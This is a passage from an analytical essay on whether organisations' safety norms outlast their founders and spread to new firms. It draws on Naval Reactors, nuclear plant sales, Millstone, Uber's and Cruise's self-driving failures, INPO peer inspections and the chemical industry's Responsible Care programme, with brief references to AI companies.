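Reports from outside Microsoft are less flattering, particularly about SharePoint, its software for sharing documents. *US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw* (Scroxton, 2026) reported in July that hackers were exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had mistakenly left out of its May security bulletin. In August, hackers were using another flaw to get past SharePoint's login checks, the latest in a series of attacks described in *Researchers warn about chained SharePoint sequence* (Jones, 2026). That month, the Swiss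 government reported a breach of its SharePoint servers that affected hundreds of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Swiss government says SharePoint-linked data breach affected hundreds of accounts*.

These attacks affected the version of SharePoint that customers run on their own servers, which is the kind of product Gates's process was designed for. The move to the cloud therefore cannot directly explain the flaws, though it might explain them indirectly if the company's attention shifted away from such products. Attackers also had much better AI tools in 2026 than in 2023, so breaches could have increased even if the company's security was improving.

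The programme has already changed leaders once, in February 2026, when Hayete Gallot replaced Charlie Bell, who had run security since before the initiative began (Ticong, 2026, *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*). By July she had consolidated engineering teams, with several hundred layoffs, and shifted money towards AI security products, according to a report in The Information relayed by PYMNTS (2026, *Microsoft's New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul*). Those cuts fell on a business that sells security products to customers, so they are weak evidence of how well Microsoft protects its own systems. Nadella, who took personal responsibility for security in 2024, is still chief executive, and his departure will be a harder test for the initiative.

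### Naval reactors after Admiral Rickover

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from its beginnings in the late 1940s until January 1982, when he was 82 and the Reagan administration declined to extend his service. His norms date from the programme's founding, unlike those in Gates's memo. He interviewed every officer who wanted to join, and his representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him. He also held two posts, one in the Navy and one in the civilian agency responsible for reactor development, which made it difficult for a superior in either to overrule him.

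The day after Rickover left, President Reagan signed an executive order that preserved this arrangement for his successors, and Congress later made its terms permanent. The director of the office, known as Naval Reactors, serves for eight years, whereas most senior officers change jobs every two or three years. The director still answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The office is responsible for the design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal of reactors. It also controls the training of reactor operators and has a say in their selection. A captain who is short of time therefore has no authority to shorten the training or relax the operating rules.

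Directors' long terms also slowed the loss of people who had known the founder. Only seven directors have followed Rickover in more than forty years. The fourth, Kirkland Donald, joined the Navy in 1975, entered the programme under Rickover, and stayed in the job until 2012. So for thirty years after Rickover, every director was someone his system had selected and trained. Directors since 2012 have had little or no experience of working under him, although the crews turned over much sooner.

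According to the Navy, its ships have never had a reactor accident, either before 1982 or since. Two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, but the Navy did not blame their reactors. The Soviet navy, by contrast, had several serious reactor accidents, including an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigating board recommended Naval Reactors to NASA as an example of how to organise for safety. It noted that the office had used the *Challenger* shuttle disaster of 1986 to train more than 5,000 of its people.

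However, a record of no accidents can't show that safety stayed the same. The Navy has usually had 100 or more reactors in service, so it has accumulated at least 4,000 reactor-years since Rickover left. Suppose that the true risk under him was one accident in 10,000 reactor-years and that it quadrupled after his departure, to one in 2,500. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of having none in 4,000 reactor-years is

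e^(−4,000/2,500) ≈ 0.20

Even if the risk had quadrupled, the chance of a perfect record would have been one in five. The record rules out a collapse in safety, but safety could still have eroded substantially.

Smaller failures give more information about how sailors behaved. In 2007, the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for weeks and then falsified the logs. It disciplined several of them and removed the captain. In 2014, the Navy dismissed at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years before anyone reported it.

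Both cases show that crews can stop following a norm while their paperwork remains perfect, even in an organisation famous for its discipline. In both, the office gave up trained reactor operators, who are scarce and expensive to replace. Seven years is a long time for violations to go undetected, but the response afterwards was severe.

Making Rickover's culture law may have helped it survive, but the law's effect is hard to isolate because it arrived within a day of his departure. The office also had no competitors or shareholders, and taxpayers covered the cost of its caution. Law alone cannot account for thirty years of strict enforcement, since it mostly gives the director powers and leaves the director to use them. Choosing directors from within the programme probably mattered too. The case suggests that a founder's norm can last for decades when successors have long tenure, authority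 over training and design, and protection from people who want faster results, though it doesn't show which of these is necessary.

### Nuclear plants sold to new owners

It is hard to know what would have happened at a single organisation without the change, because there is no comparison group. American nuclear plants come closer to an experiment. From the late 1990s, many states stopped setting the price of electricity from individual plants, and utilities transferred about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold power on the open market. Price-regulated utilities kept the other half. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

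Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two halves before and after the sales. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all plants equally, such as better equipment or a stricter regulator. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Unsafe events per reactor per year | Before sales | After sales | Change |
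|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Unsold reactors | 1.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

The sold reactors improved by 1.0, but the unsold reactors also improved by 0.5. The estimated effect of the sale is the remaining reduction of 0.5. This estimate is right only if the sold reactors would have followed the same trend as the others under their original owners.

Safety improved at the sold plants relative to the unsold ones. In an article on the research, Hausman reported fewer unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer of the regulator's more serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. Unsafe events are rare, so the individual estimates were imprecise. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had already found that the sold plants produced substantially more electricity, so the safety improvement did not come from running the reactors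 less.

Hausman attributed the new owners' attention to safety to financial incentives. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of money every day a reactor is idle. Preventing safety problems that cause shutdowns therefore protects profits. A price-regulated utility had less at stake because it could pass many of its costs on to customers. On this account, the new owners' reasons for maintaining safety had nothing to do with the norms of whoever built the plant.

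Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the results for unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and method, they found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. It became insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*, a two-page reply.

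Half of the sales had happened by 2001, so if the improvement in shutdowns depends on two much later years, it may have been a slow result of better management, or it may have been chance. An insignificant result does not show that the sales had no effect, especially when the events are this rare. Selling the plants did not noticeably damage safety on the available measures and may have improved it.

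Even that conclusion is limited, because ownership and pricing changed together and the comparison can't separate the effect of new owners from that of new incentives. Some reactors only moved to an unregulated arm of the same parent company, which may have changed few of the people in charge. Most of the others went to companies that already ran reactors. The control room crews generally stayed because their federal licences apply to a particular plant, so their assumptions about safety may have survived the sale.

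Oversight also remained strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, could shut down any plant it judged unsafe, and the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, visited sold and unsold plants alike. Hausman warned that her result might not hold under a weaker regulator, because owners have limited liability for a catastrophe and therefore too little private incentive to prevent one. She also warned that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. The most important risk, a catastrophic accident, can't be measured directly, so her data cover smaller events that presumably rise and fall with it.

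### Northeast Utilities

Northeast Utilities owned and ran the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut, and for years had a good reputation in the industry. From the mid-1980s, its executives expected competition in electricity and set out to cut costs. In a book about the company's strategy, Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argued that it held down spending on its nuclear plants while problems built up. Nobody bought the company in this period, and Bernard Fox, who became chief executive in 1993, had spent most of his career there.

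In 1992, George Galatis, an engineer, found that workers at the company's oldest reactor were moving all of its hot fuel into a storage pool too soon after shutdown, sometimes within 65 hours instead of 250. Moving it early shortened the refuelling, so the company spent less time buying power elsewhere. The practice was older than the cost cutting, so the new strategy can't have started it. But managers resisted Galatis's objection for more than a year, and he eventually took it to the regulator.

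By the end of March 1996, all three Millstone reactors were out of service and needed the NRC's approval to restart. In a review, NRC staff found that managers did not welcome dissent or the questioning attitude that the IAEA's panel had called for. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did. In 1999, the company pleaded guilty to federal charges that included making false statements about operator training. The shutdowns cost it more than a billion dollars, far more than careful maintenance would have.

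MacAvoy and Rosenthal's explanation is plausible, but the case offers no controlled comparison. Other utilities also cut costs in those years without losing all their reactors, so the way managers treated people like Galatis may have mattered as much as the budget. The case does show that a nuclear operator's safety can decline badly without a new owner. It also shows a weakness in the financial argument for safety. An idle reactor was always expensive for Northeast Utilities, yet its executives made decisions that left three idle. The expense deters managers only if they foresee a shutdown, and this one came about ten years after the cost cutting began. An evaluation of a new owner after three or four years could easily miss a decline that slow.

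Northeast Utilities sold Millstone to another power company, Dominion, in 2001, so the plant also belongs among the sold reactors in any comparison like Hausman's. Its crisis came before the sale, and so did much of its recovery, which the regulator watched closely. A before-and-after comparison of measures such as enforcement actions would credit some of that recovery to the sale. A comparison of emergency shutdowns could instead make the sale look worse than it was, because a reactor can't have one while it is switched off.

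## Whether departing staff carry safety norms to new firms

A norm that fades at one company could continue at others if the people who held it leave and start or join new firms. Engineers take their technical skill with them, but routines are harder to transfer. A former employee may remember how the old firm reviewed a near miss, but a review needs other people to attend it and someone with the authority to act on the result. A standard of acceptable risk, meaning how likely an accident has to be before work stops, is the hardest to transfer because new colleagues may have learned a different standard elsewhere.

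New firms also have more reason to want a recruit's technical skill than their caution. They can see within months whether a recruit's sensor works, but they can't see the accidents that a recruit's caution prevents. Late entrants also usually have less money and are trying to catch up, so the money and time each precaution takes matter more to them.

### What spin-offs inherit

Some of the best evidence on what new firms inherit from their founders' previous employers comes from law firms. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used fifty years of legal directories to trace the origins of 513 law firms in Silicon Valley, 137 of which had a founder who had recently worked at another firm in the area. He estimates that these spin-offs failed at a rate about 40% lower than other new firms in their first six years. But spin-offs whose parent firm had recently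 failed did so at about twice the rate of other spin-offs. Phillips's explanation is that founders bring clients and working routines with them, and that the routines can be bad.

Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, comes closer to testing whether departing staff carry a norm to a new firm. Promoting women to partner isn't a safety practice, but it depends more on a firm's customs than on its technical skill, and a new firm was free to drop its parent's custom. Phillips followed 134 law firm spin-offs and recorded how much of each parent's history had included women as partners and as associates, the junior lawyers. Spin-offs were more likely to promote a woman if their parent had a long record of women partners, and less likely if it had employed women for years mainly as associates.

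The parent's record predicted promotions better than the founder's own years of working with women partners did. This fits Phillips's view that founders copy routines, such as how a firm allocates work, sometimes without knowing what the routines do, but he did not observe the routines themselves. The study also rests on few events. Only 18 of the 134 spin-offs had promoted a woman by 1996, and his models use about 30 variables to explain those promotions. The direction of the results deserves more confidence than their size, since one estimate, taken literally, implies that a spin-off whose parent had always had women partners would promote a woman at more than 7,000 times the rate of one whose parent never had.

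Spin-offs as a group were no more likely to promote women than the 287 firms without a local parent, because some had inherited good records and others bad ones. If safety norms travel in the same way, the fact that a firm's founders came from the industry's pioneer is reassuring only if the pioneer was careful. The parent's record also mattered more than twice as much when the founders had been associates rather than partners. Earlier research that Phillips cites found that partners mostly leave because they disagree with how the firm works. People who can raise money for a company in a hazardous industry are usually senior, so they may be the leavers least likely to copy their old employer.

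Disagreement is common among founders in manufacturing too. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, traced eight of nine leading spin-offs in the early American car industry to disputes at the parent firm. Ransom Olds clashed with the main investors in his company, partly over whether to improve manufacturing to reduce defects. They forced him out in 1904, and he founded a rival. However, *Scaling Production* argues that some of the key firms that Klepper (2007) treated as spin-offs, in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, may not have been spin-offs. Founders who leave after a dispute can still take a great deal with them. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, examined every entrant to the laser industry up to 1994 and found that spin-offs inherited knowledge that shaped them from the start.

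If staff who disagree with a firm's approach to safety are more likely to leave and start companies, the spin-offs would vary more than their parent did, with some stricter and others looser. Suppose that 70 of a firm's 100 engineers are content with its approach, 20 find it too cautious and 10 find it too lax. Each year, 1% of the contented engineers and 5% of the others leave to start companies. The expected numbers of founders are then 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5. Engineers who found the firm too cautious are 20% of its staff but 45% of the new founders, while those who found it too lax rise from 10% to 23%. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its approach to safety, and a later section examines what they took with them.

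Founder turnover can itself cause these departures. Klepper and Thompson's review found that firms in several industries produced more spin-offs around the time of a takeover, and that semiconductor firms produced more after hiring an outside chief executive. A change of control may therefore disperse the people who held the old safety norm just as the firm stops rewarding it.

### From Google to Uber

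Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, years before most of its competitors. In the early years it put two people in each test car, one ready to take the wheel and one watching the software. From 2015 it published monthly reports that described its cars' crashes.

Its most expensive precaution was to drop a product that drove cars on motorways, after a trial in 2012 and 2013. Employees who commuted in the cars had promised to watch the road at all times, but cameras recorded them looking at their phones, putting on make-up and even napping. Google decided instead to build cars that would never need a driver to take over. It also had commercial reasons to prefer a fully driverless car, but it gave up a product it could have sold much sooner. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016.

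Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's original engineers, left in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, with other former Google staff. Uber agreed to buy Otto that August and put him in charge of its self-driving work. In December, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without the state testing permit that other companies had obtained. One of its cars ran a red light on the first day. California revoked the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit.

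Levandowski had not shared all of Google's caution while he worked there. Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker in 2018 that Levandowski had altered the software in 2011 so that he could take test cars on routes the project had ruled out. Levandowski told Duhigg that for people whose job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern". Chris Urmson, who led the project for several years, also left in 2016 and co-founded a different self-driving company, Aurora. The two men held quite different views of the project they had worked on, so people leaving Google would not all have carried the same safety norms with them.

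Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Levandowski had taken about 14,000 confidential files, including designs for laser sensors. Uber fired him that May, and he later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received a presidential pardon. The companies fought over sensor designs rather than how Google supervised its test drivers, which is a fair guide to what competitors valued in Google's staff.

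At least one person tried to bring stricter safety habits to Uber. Robbie Miller, an operations manager who had worked on Google's self-driving project and then at Otto, emailed Uber executives in March 2018, five days before one of the company's test cars killed someone. He warned that the cars were being damaged nearly every other day. According to The Information, which published his account that December, he recommended a much smaller fleet and two people in every car.

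### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a marked crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the human operator in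 the meantime. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

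The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause but attributed several contributing failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It banned operators from using phones, and each car had a camera that could have helped enforce the ban, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

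In the middle of that period, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It said that a new tablet had made the second person's work simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. Uber removed this precaution while it had its own evidence that operators did not always watch the road.

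This is good evidence that hiring from a pioneer doesn't guarantee that the new firm will adopt the pioneer's precautions. It is weaker evidence that Levandowski brought carelessness with him, because Uber had started the division in 2015, largely with robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, and changed the crews about four months after firing him. The NTSB studied only the company that had the crash, so its report can't show how many other firms would have failed the same inspection.

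### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing the next day, a week before Arizona suspended its permission, and did not return to public roads for nine months. It then limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It put two people in each car again and installed cameras that set off a chime when the driver looked away. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. The company also worked with Volvo to keep the car's own emergency braking on, partly by changing the frequency of its radars, so the technical obstacle could be overcome. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

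These changes suggest that Uber learned from an accident what it had not learned from its Google recruits. That is probably right, but Uber still needed recruits to carry out the reform. It created a safety department separate from the engineers, under a new manager with long experience in the field. It also hired someone from aviation safety to head the department's operational safety team. This person had already set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks, at a previous employer. So safety practices reached Uber through hiring, but from another industry and only after the company had decided it wanted them. Miller had offered similar advice a few days before the accident, from a position with less authority.

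Nobody can tell whether the reform would have lasted. Uber made it during a federal investigation, when carelessness would have done the company especially serious harm. In 2019 it expected the new management system to take four or five years to complete, but it sold the division in January 2021. The buyer, Aurora, which Google's former project leader had co-founded, acquired Uber's cars, staff and unfinished safety system. In April 2024, more than three years after the sale, the NTSB closed its recommendation that Uber finish the system, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

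Learning from accidents is also dangerous. A test car can kill one or two people before its developer reconsiders its approach, but with some technologies the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

### What other companies disclosed

If the whole industry had learned from the crash, other developers should have become more open about their precautions. In 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had already invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment covering twelve topics, such as how a car detects hazards and what it does when a system fails. Waymo published its report that October. Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

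FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reports that by the summer of 2020, two years after Uber's widely publicised fatal crash, 66 companies had received permits to test self-driving vehicles in California, but only 23 had filed a self-assessment. Ensar Becic, who managed the NTSB's work on the crash, said some of the reports were detailed and technical "while some are marketing brochures". A missing report doesn't prove that a company was careless, since some permit holders hardly tested at all, but a report took little effort to write.

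The NTSB judged the self-assessments to have "very limited benefit". They were voluntary and NHTSA did not evaluate them, so a company lost nothing by writing a vague one. In letters in December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require the reports and to check whether each company's safeguards were adequate. The NTSB's list shows neither recommendation as closed. Laing (2020) reports in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber published an expanded assessment in August 2020 and promised to disclose more. The company with the worst record was therefore among the more forthcoming, which fits the idea that firms learn mostly from their own accidents.

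Cruise had seen what happened to Uber, and by 2023 it was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October that year, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A human driver had caused the first collision, so Cruise's conduct afterwards did the company the most damage. Its early public statements left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators the next day, staff played a video of the crash, sometimes over a faulty connection, and did not point out that the taxi had dragged her. More than 100 employees already knew this, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate.

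California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. Kyle Vogt, who had co-founded Cruise in 2013, was chief executive during the crash and its aftermath until he resigned in November 2023, so a founder's departure cannot explain the company's failure. Ownership by General Motors, a century-old carmaker with its own safety staff and procedures, was not enough to prevent it either.

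Waymo's record is much better. At the start of 2026, its published figures covered 127 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. Waymo estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. It publishes the underlying data so that others can check these estimates. The distance is still too short to say much about deaths alone, because American drivers would average only one or two deaths over that many miles.

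Waymo built this record after Levandowski, Urmson and several other early leaders had left, although Dmitri Dolgov, one of the first engineers, has been co-chief executive since 2021. A low crash rate is evidence of good technology, but only indirectly of a willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A dispute in Austin, Texas, tests that willingness more directly. In the autumn of 2025, the school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and asked the company to keep them off the roads while children were getting on and off, until it fixed the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to update their software, but the district said the company refused to suspend its service during those hours. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

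## How nuclear operators police one another, and which new firms have joined

Since 1979, US utilities have paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country and presses the worst performers to improve. Waymo, by contrast, had no power to inspect Uber or Cruise, so a self-driving car company with good safety practices could do little about competitors without them. Peer enforcement like INPO's could preserve a safety norm after its founders leave, because a company that lost interest in the norm would still face inspection and pressure from the others. It could also spread the norm to later entrants, provided they join.

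### Why utilities created INPO

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there recognised the problem in time, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

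Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, partly so that plants could learn from each other's near-accidents. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that every organisation authorised to build or run a commercial nuclear plant had belonged to it continuously since then. In 2007 it had 27 members, about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues.

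In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first decade, the political scientist Joseph Rees found that many utilities had run their reactors much as they ran coal plants, and that INPO's leaders wanted to replace this attitude with the discipline of the nuclear navy. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff had come through Admiral Rickover's programme. In this case, people who left a pioneer carried its safety norms to other organisations. Unlike Robbie Miller at Uber, they worked for a body that could pressure chief executives.

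### Inspections, ratings and penalties

INPO and its members agree on performance objectives that exceed the legal minimum. Roughly every two years, a team visits each plant to see how well it meets them. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who can recognise a shortcut because they do the same job at their own plants. Members lent more than 600 people for short assignments like this in 2006. The team also assesses the plant's safety culture and discusses it with the utility's chief executive at the end of the visit. The plant then receives a written report and a numerical rating.

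According to Rees, INPO's president gathered the chief executives once a year and showed them the latest rating for every plant, so each of them could see whose was worst. The ratings were otherwise confidential. INPO tells members not to share plant-specific results or use its material for commercial advantage. This secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

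If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive contacts the utility's chief executive, then its board if necessary. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though by 2007 it had never done so. Suspension would be a serious threat because it would make insurance harder to get. The federal regulator, the NRC, requires plant owners to carry property insurance, and the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read the inspection reports of the members it covers. Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, argues that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, since a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

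INPO can also apply pressure through training. An accrediting board that works with INPO reviews each plant's courses for operators and maintenance staff, and can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Scott Morris, a former NRC official, says the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Accreditation may matter as much for a safety norm as the inspections do, because no single chief executive can lower the standard for how newcomers learn the job.

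Peer pressure has been weaker without the regulator's help. Rees described Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, whose managers INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and its top executives left within months. INPO's criticism had much more force once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

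### Why competitors put up with it

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the utilities' dependence on one another's behaviour, which gives them a reason to police one another. A serious accident at one plant can turn the public and politicians against all of them. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, led Germany to close its own reactors.

Some invented numbers show how strong this interest can be. Suppose that 27 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that would close the whole industry. A company's own plants then give it a 0.1% chance of being shut down that year. The other 26 companies together add

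1 − 0.999^26 ≈ 2.6%

A company that made its own plants perfectly safe would remove less than 4% of its risk of closure. To remove more, it has to get the other companies to improve, and it is reasonable for it to accept inspections at its own plants in return.

American law also ties operators together financially. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors have to contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. The owner of ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney argues that utilities created INPO so quickly because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring one another.

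Cooperation was also easy when INPO started, because most utilities were regional monopolies and did not compete for customers. A utility in Ohio could help one in Georgia run its reactors better without losing business. INPO reports that members reaffirmed its mission after many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so the arrangement has since survived some rivalry.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

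American reactors performed much better after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, median output was above 91% of the maximum, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

This can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Camacho mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to it, but the modelling had to rely on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

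INPO has also missed serious problems. Northeast Utilities was a member the whole time safety at Millstone was deteriorating. INPO had been inspecting Davis-Besse for more than twenty years when workers there found, in 2002, that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water.

The response was better than in 1977. INPO sent the rest of the industry a report on the weaknesses in Davis-Besse's safety culture, and every American plant carried out the report's recommendations. INPO has therefore been better at spreading lessons after a failure than at detecting the failure. Companies outside the network would miss much of that benefit.

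### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried peer regulation without inspections or penalties. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

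Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a federal register in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and followed about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

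After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly by the researchers' estimates. Releases were falling across the industry, so the association could truthfully report that its members were getting cleaner, even though the programme had apparently not caused the decline.

Members had also tended to be dirtier than similar companies before they joined. This is consistent with adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim. When anyone can join a programme and nobody checks what members do, companies with poor records gain the most from membership. Companies with good records gain little and may not want the association. Membership of a new industry body, such as AI's Frontier Model Forum, is therefore not evidence of care unless the body checks what its members do. The members King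 and Lenox studied were also often large and well known, so some may have joined because the public was watching them rather than to hide a bad record.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies joined. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study the same year, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an industrial accident by about 69%.

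The results for accidents are more relevant to safety culture, and they suggest that self-regulation can help even without penalties. Companies may have more reason to prevent accidents than routine pollution, because an accident destroys their own equipment and embarrasses their competitors, while routine pollution mostly harms people outside the industry. Both studies predict whether a company would join from features that are assumed not to otherwise affect its pollution or accidents. This assumption is difficult to check, so the size of the accident effect is uncertain. From the mid-2000s, the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

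After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the presidential commission that investigated it recommended an oil industry safety body modelled on INPO, according to NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model* (2011). The commission's co-chairman had said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The industry created its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. INPO, by contrast, does no lobbying because it believes promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility.

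### The reactor start-ups

For most of INPO's history, its members were the only companies running commercial reactors in the United States. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a programme that changed this, the Reactor Pilot Program. It aimed to get at least three new test reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy would authorise the reactors, and the NRC would only advise.

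The department chose eleven projects from ten companies that August. *Trump's nuclear policy favors startups, widening industry rifts* (Camacho, 2025) reports that eight of the ten had started in the San Francisco Bay Area or had executives from the technology industry. Established reactor makers such as Westinghouse did not take part. Three participants had sued the NRC, arguing that it should have no authority over some small reactors.

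The programme put speed first. Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* quotes a department lawyer telling the companies that officials would do "whatever we need" to keep the government from making them miss the deadline. NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) describes how the department also rewrote its safety and security standards and exempted the reactors from environmental reviews. The department said that the rules it cut were unnecessary and that safety had not suffered.

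In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies Camacho counted in the programme that belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The scheme had 11 reactor vendors in all, including newer companies such as TerraPower and X-energy. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. It said all these companies together made up most of the leading companies in new nuclear power, and that the few it had not spoken to included some in the pilot programme.

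The other eight participants gave Camacho varied answers:

- Oklo hoped to join the supplier scheme as early as 2026.
- Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy indicated that they might take part in INPO's programmes but did not commit themselves.
- Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they planned to join.
- Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

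Aalo gave the fullest reasons for not yet committing to INPO. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the company, said that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors needed careful thought, and that it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, he said, Aalo would follow good practices from INPO and other sources. Morris said newcomers hold back because they have not experienced INPO's benefits and tend to see it as more red tape.

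Aalo's reasons have some merit. INPO developed its methods for large plants run by experienced utilities, and a small reactor contains much less radioactive material. Whether a company joins the supplier scheme is also weak evidence of its attitude to safety. According to INPO's 2007 account, the scheme lets suppliers exchange experience without committing them to the inspections and ratings that utilities accept, so even Natura may not have agreed to those. But a company that adopts INPO's practices without its inspectors is assessing itself, as the early members of Responsible Care did.

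### What happened after the deadline

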